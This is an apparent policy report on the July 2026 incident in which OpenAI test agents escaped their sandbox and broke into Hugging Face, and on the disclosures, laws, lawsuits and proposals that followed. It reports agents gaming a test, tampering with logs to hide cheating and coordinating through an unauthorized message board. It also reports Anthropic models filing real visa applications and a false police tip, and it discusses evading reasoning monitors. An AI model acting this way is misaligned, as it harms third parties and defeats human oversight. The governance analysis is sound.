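OpenAI admitted the connection a day after discovering it. Booth reports that no law required it to do so, because state laws on AI incidents covered only far more serious harm. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, welcomed the decision but said "the law shouldn't give them a choice".

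By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page technical account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asking for far more information "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted a detailed transcript. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after finishing a review with outside advisers.

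OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its admission. Some delay was reasonable, because OpenAI had months of activity to reconstruct and other companies had flaws to fix. But the report left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's report.

METR and Redwood partly checked OpenAI's account. Three of their researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They took no payment and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

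OpenAI also had a lot of control over the investigation. It limited the work mainly to 7–13 July, and the agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators said they had noted in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions. The findings about the agents' behavior that week are therefore fairly reliable, but the public must rely on OpenAI's own account of most of what happened in May and June and of how well its repairs work.

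Soon after OpenAI's admission, METR had proposed that independent investigators be allowed to run the models involved, search the training data and judge whether the company's remedies would address the cause. The agreement did not let them judge the remedies. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Khlaaf argued that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and airplane systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect, AI companies can give them access too. This is a good argument for wider access, though nuclear and aviation investigators usually have legal powers that METR lacks.

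OpenAI's openness in July is also a weak test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim had already announced the attack. An incident that nobody outside the company had noticed would be a better test. After the attack, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about a hijacked German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

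### Disclosures by Meta and Anthropic

Other companies also disclosed incidents. In early August, Meta reported that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organization's system. Meta blamed a configuration error by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

In October Anthropic described several unintended actions by its models during testing. In one case, recounted in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported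 the episode to the government.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. The police criticized the delay, which was much longer than the ten days between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's first useful alert.

These incidents did little damage, but they weaken a claim Anthropic made in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safety measures prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. One of its models had already sent the false tip by then, but Anthropic had not yet noticed. Its October disclosure was useful partly because it revealed incidents that outsiders might never have traced to an AI company.

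### What OpenAI did and what it promised

The table separates the measures that OpenAI had taken by the end of August 2026 from those it was still working on.

| Area | Done | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|
| The main model behind the attack | Deactivated it and cut off researchers' access | None announced |
| Training | Paused some work for two weeks and the largest training run until 28 August | Teaching agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorized instructions |
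| Isolation | Built more controls on internet access for risky work | Stronger isolation of computers that run code written by models |
| Monitoring | Required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | Automatic shutdown in severe cases |

Under the new procedures, automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. If the monitors recognize an attack like July's and the staff follow the rule, the attack could therefore still continue for about an hour after detection.

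OpenAI expected the new controls to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20% (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). This is a substantial burden for a company competing to release models quickly, and it falls mainly on OpenAI, whose tests caused the harm.

It is less clear how much of this the attack caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its written policy already committed it to pausing development at that level. But OpenAI later wrote that it had paused certain training after the attack to strengthen its systems. The attack probably made the changes faster and broader, but OpenAI would have had to make some of them anyway because of Astra.

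Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behavior, which limits what companies can learn by monitoring it. The reasoning was unusually informative in July because the agents discussed their cheating openly and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Monitoring would be less useful if later models learned to leave plans to cheat out of their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce that risk, but no outside investigator has reported whether it succeeded.

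### Proposals to slow AI development

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI development. It appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, so the attack probably helped it get attention. But the letter was about the pace of research rather than the safety of tests, and its supporters may well have had the idea earlier.

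Companies committed to very little by using the word "pacing." Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases, and OpenAI was pausing some work, but neither was stopping. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became too capable to control, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, five months before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

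In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require leading AI companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei did not support a general pause.

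Later that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman proposed measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

By early December both plans were still proposals. Of their parts, independent evaluators inside companies would probably have had the best chance of preventing the July attack. An evaluator who saw the agents' behavior in late May could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests, though OpenAI's own staff saw it too and the warning did not reach the right people. A waiting period between models would not have helped, because the attack happened during testing.

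Limits based on perplexity seem an especially poor fit. The main model behind the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly that same month, and it was dangerous because of its persistence and the missing safeguards. In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also warned that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI had found that a reinforcement learning run that contributed to the main model behind the attack had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run.

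## How governments and courts responded to the agent attack

California's SB 53 was the main American law on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which news coverage often paired with SB 53, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could not have applied to the July attack.

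### Why California's law did not require a report

According to Booth, both laws make a company disclose only incidents that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. This is not quite right. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses those figures to define a "catastrophic risk". It then lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report, and only one of them depends on harm on that scale:

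| Kind of incident | Harm required | Did the July attack qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior | Death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
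| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it comes from certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control. The agents did both, but they did not do enough damage to meet the law's definition.

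The remaining category is deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack might meet some of this category's conditions but probably not all of them. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

Later, in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than the company, since METR and Redwood had found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

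The law also excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interpreted this exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. That interpretation seems too broad, because ExploitGym measured how well agents could exploit vulnerabilities, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought an attack with no injuries and little financial damage was far from the disasters the law describes. One could reply that the agents had administrator-level access to servers that many other companies depend on. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16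 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so he could not have considered most of the evidence of concealment.

### What a report would have contained

Even if SB 53 had applied, the public would have learned very little from it. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to send the Office of Emergency Services the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The deadline is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names. OpenAI publicly admitted its agents' role a day after connecting them to the break-in, sooner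 and in more detail than SB 53 would have required. The admission would also have met New York's 72-hour deadline.

Arnold and Llerena object that these laws let a company decide whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe before it has to report anything, although officials need the report to judge that themselves. This seems right, especially since the report is so short. A spokesperson for the emergency office replied that SB 53 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. But a rule covering any loss of control that affects an outside organization would be much narrower and would have covered the July attack.

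A broader rule can also backfire. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, it has a reason to assess fewer risks or to assess them less carefully. They suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments, letting companies combine minor events into periodic reports, and keeping trade secrets confidential. Regulators could then adjust the list of reportable incidents without a new statute.

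### The bill California vetoed

California had come close to adopting a stronger law, SB 1047, which would have required leading AI companies to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that its focus on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. OpenAI had also opposed the bill, as had eight members of Congress from California, who called the dangers "hypothetical".

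Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right, because the bill's definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, though the incident also had to increase the risk of a much larger harm. It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Auditors who visited once a year could easily have missed agents that began misbehaving in late May, but they might have noticed earlier that OpenAI did not monitor these tests as closely as its other work.

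LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes two other bills that Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to designate independent organizations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither bill requires a kill switch. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so the attack can at most explain why the bills passed when they did.

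OpenAI also changed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whether or not an incident occurs. But OpenAI soon faced questions about whether it had complied with the existing law. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

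### Bills in Congress

Congress was considering a federal AI law before the attack. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a 269-page draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to ArcaMax. The draft would probably suspend at least part of SB 53. The proposals that followed the attack were mostly narrower, and none had become law by early December.

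| Date | Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the government order it | Introduced in the House |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act | Direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write security standards for AI agents | Introduced in the House |
| 10 September | Safety bill under discussion by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune | Set "commonsense guardrails", in Klobuchar's words | Reported as in negotiation |
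| 1 October | Liability bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, under both criminal and civil law | Introduced in the Senate |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill's text is time-stamped 1:07 p.m. on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the attack did not give the sponsors the idea, though it helped them make their case.

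The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems costing over $100 million in computing power. It would require them to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day.

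*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the July attack. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI would have a good answer, though, because the bill does not define "other structured testing". The sponsors should probably limit the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the company.

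A kill switch would not have solved the main problem in July either, because OpenAI could stop its agents but did not know for several days that they were attacking anyone. Rep. Ted Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

With the Stop Rogue AI Act, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want NIST to publish standards within a year of the bill's passage. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that organizations that use agents would keep an up-to-date inventory of them and tamper-proof records of their actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

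Gottheimer said the bill would help companies know who is behind the agents on their networks. It would do less for a victim like Hugging Face, because an intruder's agents would not appear in the company's inventory of agents. Unalterable records at OpenAI would have been more useful, since the agents interfered with logs there. A related bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

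People familiar with the negotiations told the news outlet Semafor that the Senate bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only realistic chance of AI safety legislation before the November elections. According to LaCasse, they also said the main motivation for it was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. The attack may have made senators more receptive to that warning, but it was not the main reason these sources gave. OpenAI was also urging Congress that week to pass national safety requirements. Congress did not pass a law before the elections.

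### The Senate hearing and the new caucus

In September, Senator Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the attack and invited him to a subcommittee hearing on the 30th, but Altman declined to appear. Several senators worried that stricter American rules would help China. Gary Peters said Congress was caught "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst predicted that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego replied that China's government restricts the internet so tightly that it was unlikely to let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His point is reasonable for agents inside China, but it does not settle whether China would slow its research.

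Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, recommended evaluating models independently throughout their development and keeping their reasoning readable. When Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways people could not follow, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". One OpenAI model had already produced partly unreadable reasoning the year before. If such reasoning becomes common, the monitoring OpenAI introduced after the attack will be much harder for companies to use.

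Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos described a different kind of attack, in which a person used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system directed the attacker toward the network that ran the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution that would also have stopped the 414s and Mirai.

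In November, 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered it notable that seven were Republicans, because the White House opposed regulating AI. The founders cited the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own disclosures. The caucus cannot make rules, but it plans to promote bipartisan bills and have developers and independent experts brief members after incidents.

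### The White House's voluntary measures

The Trump administration preferred agreements with companies to new laws. In early September, according to Sabin, American officials were still urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI. The administration had shown a voluntary security framework to a few technology companies in August, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the details.

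On 29 September President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is simply the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The main federal measures that followed were these:

| Date | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | The White House's AI task force tells developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm | A demand with no AI reporting statute behind it |
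| October 2026 | NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publish guidance on incidents during training and testing | Voluntary |
| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, under the accord |
| 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary, under the accord |

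Reuters reported the last two deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The order is odd because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due. The auditors can start by learning how each company works, but a company could choose an auditor who expects little of it. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone outside the company learns the results.

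The task force demanded immediate disclosure after Anthropic revealed that its models had taken unauthorized actions during testing, including filing the visa applications. According to Hoefer, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. The administration can pressure companies that want government contracts, but this pressure is less predictable than a law with a deadline and a penalty.

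### A broader definition of an incident

The October guidance defines an AI incident much better than the state laws do. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the rules or security measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. It does not count if an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause, because that is a more familiar kind of security problem.

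The July attack clearly fits this definition. The agents' use of the unauthorized message board in late May, when nobody yet knew of any damage, probably does too. The agencies also ask companies to share near-misses, meaning events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. After an incident, a company should preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before it restarts the system.

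If OpenAI had followed this guidance in May, it would probably have stopped the tests. But the guidance is voluntary, and SB 53, which is binding, did not apply to the attack.

California could make the federal guidance binding for some companies. SB 53 lets the state's emergency office accept a federal guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the document's reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. A company that chose this option would violate state law if it broke the federal standards. Nevada did something similar in 2009 when it wrote the payment card standard into law. Under SB 53, though, each company could still choose the state's narrower rules, so those with the most to report are unlikely to choose the federal standards.

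Companies also have a legal reason to say little. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation has dealt with this partly by shielding pilots from some penalties when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A similar rule for near-misses at AI companies would be sensible, as long as it did not protect a company from claims by people it had harmed.

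### The suit under California's computer-access law

On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face violated the state's computer-access law. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. It did not ask for money. OpenAI acknowledged that the break-in was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit", Liu reports.

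Although breaking into computers is already illegal, such an order would give OpenAI another reason to take precautions, because a court can punish a company for disobeying it. The order would be hard to write, however, because OpenAI cannot guarantee that no agent will ever escape. A court would have to decide whether to punish every escape or only those that better controls would have prevented.

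LASST may also have trouble showing that it has the right to sue. California's statute generally gives that right to the owner or lessee of a computer who suffers damage or loss, which describes Hugging Face much better than a nonprofit like LASST. Even if LASST can sue, it must still address what OpenAI knew.

### The problem of proving intent

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign government had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, people would call it cyber-espionage and an indictment might follow. OpenAI's position is different because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires that a person intended the unauthorized access, and OpenAI's staff do not seem to have wanted the break-in.

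California's law usually requires a person to have accessed the computer "knowingly". That may be easier to prove than a deliberate plan to attack Hugging Face, but someone must still have known. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in late May that its leaders did not understand. Some American courts have attributed employees' collective knowledge to their company, while others have refused. Even if a court combined the employees' knowledge, the public evidence shows only that OpenAI should have expected unauthorized access somewhere, not that anyone knew about the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening.

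Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate subcommittee that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent. He said that negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws might already apply, but expected "a lot of confusing case law". Ohm asked Congress to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful.

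Hawley put the idea more simply: "if you break it, you pay for it". Under this rule, courts would not have to decide which precautions a company should have taken inside a secret research program, and the company that chose to run the test would bear the cost. But Ohm's version would not have covered the July attack, which injured nobody and did not damage critical infrastructure.

The main drawback is that companies might run fewer dangerous tests and so learn less about their models before release. Congress could reduce this risk by making companies equally liable for harm after release, since skipping a test would then save them little. Criminal liability should be harder to establish. If an agent escapes despite good isolation, the company should pay for the damage, but its engineers should not face prison. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, by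 Graham (2026), describes the Hawley and Murphy bill as covering both civil and criminal liability. It would be safer to limit strict liability to the civil part.

### California's own lawsuit

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, mostly avoided the problem of intent by using other laws. His office investigated the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported in September. On 16 November, his office sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

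The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main accusations. It alleges that OpenAI tested models in a badly secured environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models in secure environments under close supervision. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true, but OpenAI's own report supports much of the first.

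According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The state does not explain in its opening allegations what counted as losing control, so some cases may have been minor. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. The company had answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

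The admission illustrates the difficulty Hoefer described. OpenAI told the state about 80 losses of control, and the state cited that number in a lawsuit. Other companies may respond by counting less carefully or by saying as little as possible. Still, a regulator cannot ignore 80 losses of control just because the company reported them honestly. A law requiring every company to report such incidents would remove much of the advantage of staying quiet.

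The state wants a judge to stop the practices and make OpenAI repay the people and organizations that lost money because of them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant. But courts can count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting pieces of misleading marketing for its pelvic mesh implants. The state's claim about misleading statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than its claim about the attack.

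The public nuisance claim is less certain. California law defines a public nuisance as something harmful or obstructive that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Local governments in the state made this claim against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. But the lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas the attack on Hugging Face was over. The state argues that OpenAI's testing remains dangerous and cites similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases with sensitive health information. OpenAI can reply that it has since changed its safeguards. The outcome may depend on whether those changes work. Outside investigators did not have permission to assess that in August.

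OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support this, but they are a weak defense, because if several companies test dangerous models carelessly, the state has reason to investigate the others too.

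### The European inquiries

The European Union already had binding rules for the companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against security threats and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can examine models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

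By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover this kind of testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The main model behind the July attack was unreleased, and the agents were taking an internal test.

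The Commission has some good replies. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, so the exemption may not cover all of them. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to address risks from developing them, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. Finally, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI never intended to test its agents on Hugging Face.

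A narrow reading of the exemption seems to fit its purpose better. It makes sense to exempt researchers while their work stays in the laboratory, but not once their agents break into another company's servers. The Commission also has a timing problem, because its enforcement powers began about three weeks after the July attack ended. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what happened earlier. But the duties already applied in July, and the Commission can also examine how OpenAI has tested its models since.

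## How far the earlier pattern applies to AI agents

By early December 2026, governments, companies and users had had more than four months to react to the July attack. That is long enough for a first check on whether they are behaving as people did after earlier incidents, which suggest five expectations:

| Expectation | Earlier example | Since July 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials meet and legislators introduce bills within days or weeks | Researchers and officials met within a week of the Morris worm | Two House bills within days of OpenAI's admission | Match |
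| Voluntary bodies appear within months | CERT started about a month after the worm | White House accord after ten weeks; outside auditors due by 31 December | Match on timing, doubtful on substance |
| Statutes take years and often need a second incident | Breach notification laws spread only after ChoicePoint | No federal law; two California laws that legislators had drafted earlier | Too early to judge |
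| Remedies come from ideas already available | The FTC recommended better device passwords before Mirai | Kill switches and outside audits | Match |
| Few users leave | The number of internet hosts nearly tripled in the year after the worm | Millions of new accounts for agents | No sign of a loss, but no good measure |

This is a lenient test, because most of the earlier incidents are famous for the rules that followed them.

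### What has happened since July

Congress reacted even faster than the earlier cases would suggest. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. In 2026 legislators proposed remedies before the public knew that the agents had worked together through a message board, whereas in 1988 the people who had fought the worm compared their findings before they recommended anything.

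The voluntary measures also arrived on time. The September accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Each company also promised to announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January, but the auditors have no deadline.

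None of this yet gives victims a team to call, as CERT did. The accord covers how six companies supervise themselves. A company in Hugging Face's position would still have to work out on its own whose agents were attacking it.

It is too early to say whether statutes will take years, but the AI Kill Switch Act will almost certainly not pass in 2026, as its sponsor intended. California could be quicker. Its legislature passed the first breach notification law less than five months after the payroll break-in, because the text already existed and every legislator had received a letter about the stolen data.

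Similar conditions exist now. In September Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on AI safety, including the kill switch he had vetoed two years earlier. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. They came out on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Under them, the state would set minimum standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, widen incident reporting, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

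These proposals also draw heavily on ideas that existed before the incident. That fits the earlier pattern, but so would almost any response, since it is hard to imagine a remedy with no predecessor. It is more useful to ask whether the old ideas address what went wrong. Wider incident reporting does, but California's proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, does not, because the agents in July were trying to beat a test rather than build a new model. The cap may be a good idea, but it resembles the provisions of the Patriot Act that had little to do with how the September 11 hijackers got onto the planes.

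One new development affecting users does not fit the earlier cases. The Record, the news site that published Smalley's article on the House caucus, reported on 12 November that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. If enough websites do this, customers can lose the use of their agents even if they trust them completely. One airline does not establish a trend, but a survey of users' confidence would not measure this effect.

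### Competing accounts of the attack

People who accept the same facts about July disagree about what kind of failure it was, and each account supports a different remedy.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that complex technologies will sometimes produce accidents, which he called "normal accidents", however well people manage them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the July incident. Its best argument is that an accident at home, with little damage and a motive that people can work out, is a chance to prepare for deliberate attacks by people who will never explain their methods. The Foundation wants experts to start building a network of responders now, since the one that grew out of CERT took over 15 years. It warns that banning whole categories of experiment could hold back progress without making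 anyone safer.

The case for more responders is sound, but the July incident does not fit Perrow's idea of a "normal accident" well. He was writing about failures that even flawless management could not prevent, whereas OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and did not monitor the tests closely. Perrow also thought that society might have to redesign or abandon some accident-prone technologies, as the Foundation acknowledges. There are many options between banning dangerous experiments and allowing them on computers with a path to the internet.

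Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blames OpenAI and the way it described the incident. OpenAI said its models were so capable that they broke out, which made its apology partly an advertisement. Klonick argues that this description leads lawmakers toward kill switches, the remedy for a machine that is too powerful. The facts point to a company that lowered its safeguards, built a poor test environment and exposed a third party to harm, with no clear liability and no duty to disclose. Klonick would require incident reports, independent audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders.

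Klonick also worries about getting stuck with the wrong rule. Her example is the cookie notice, which websites still display although people know it does little good. This is a strong argument, and the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing supports it. But Klonick wrote in July, before the investigators reported that about 700 agents had worked together. Ordinary carelessness let the agents out, but it does not explain why so many of them cooperated in an attack that some had recognized as unauthorized. The kill switch bill would also require incident reports, so it is not entirely the wrong fix.

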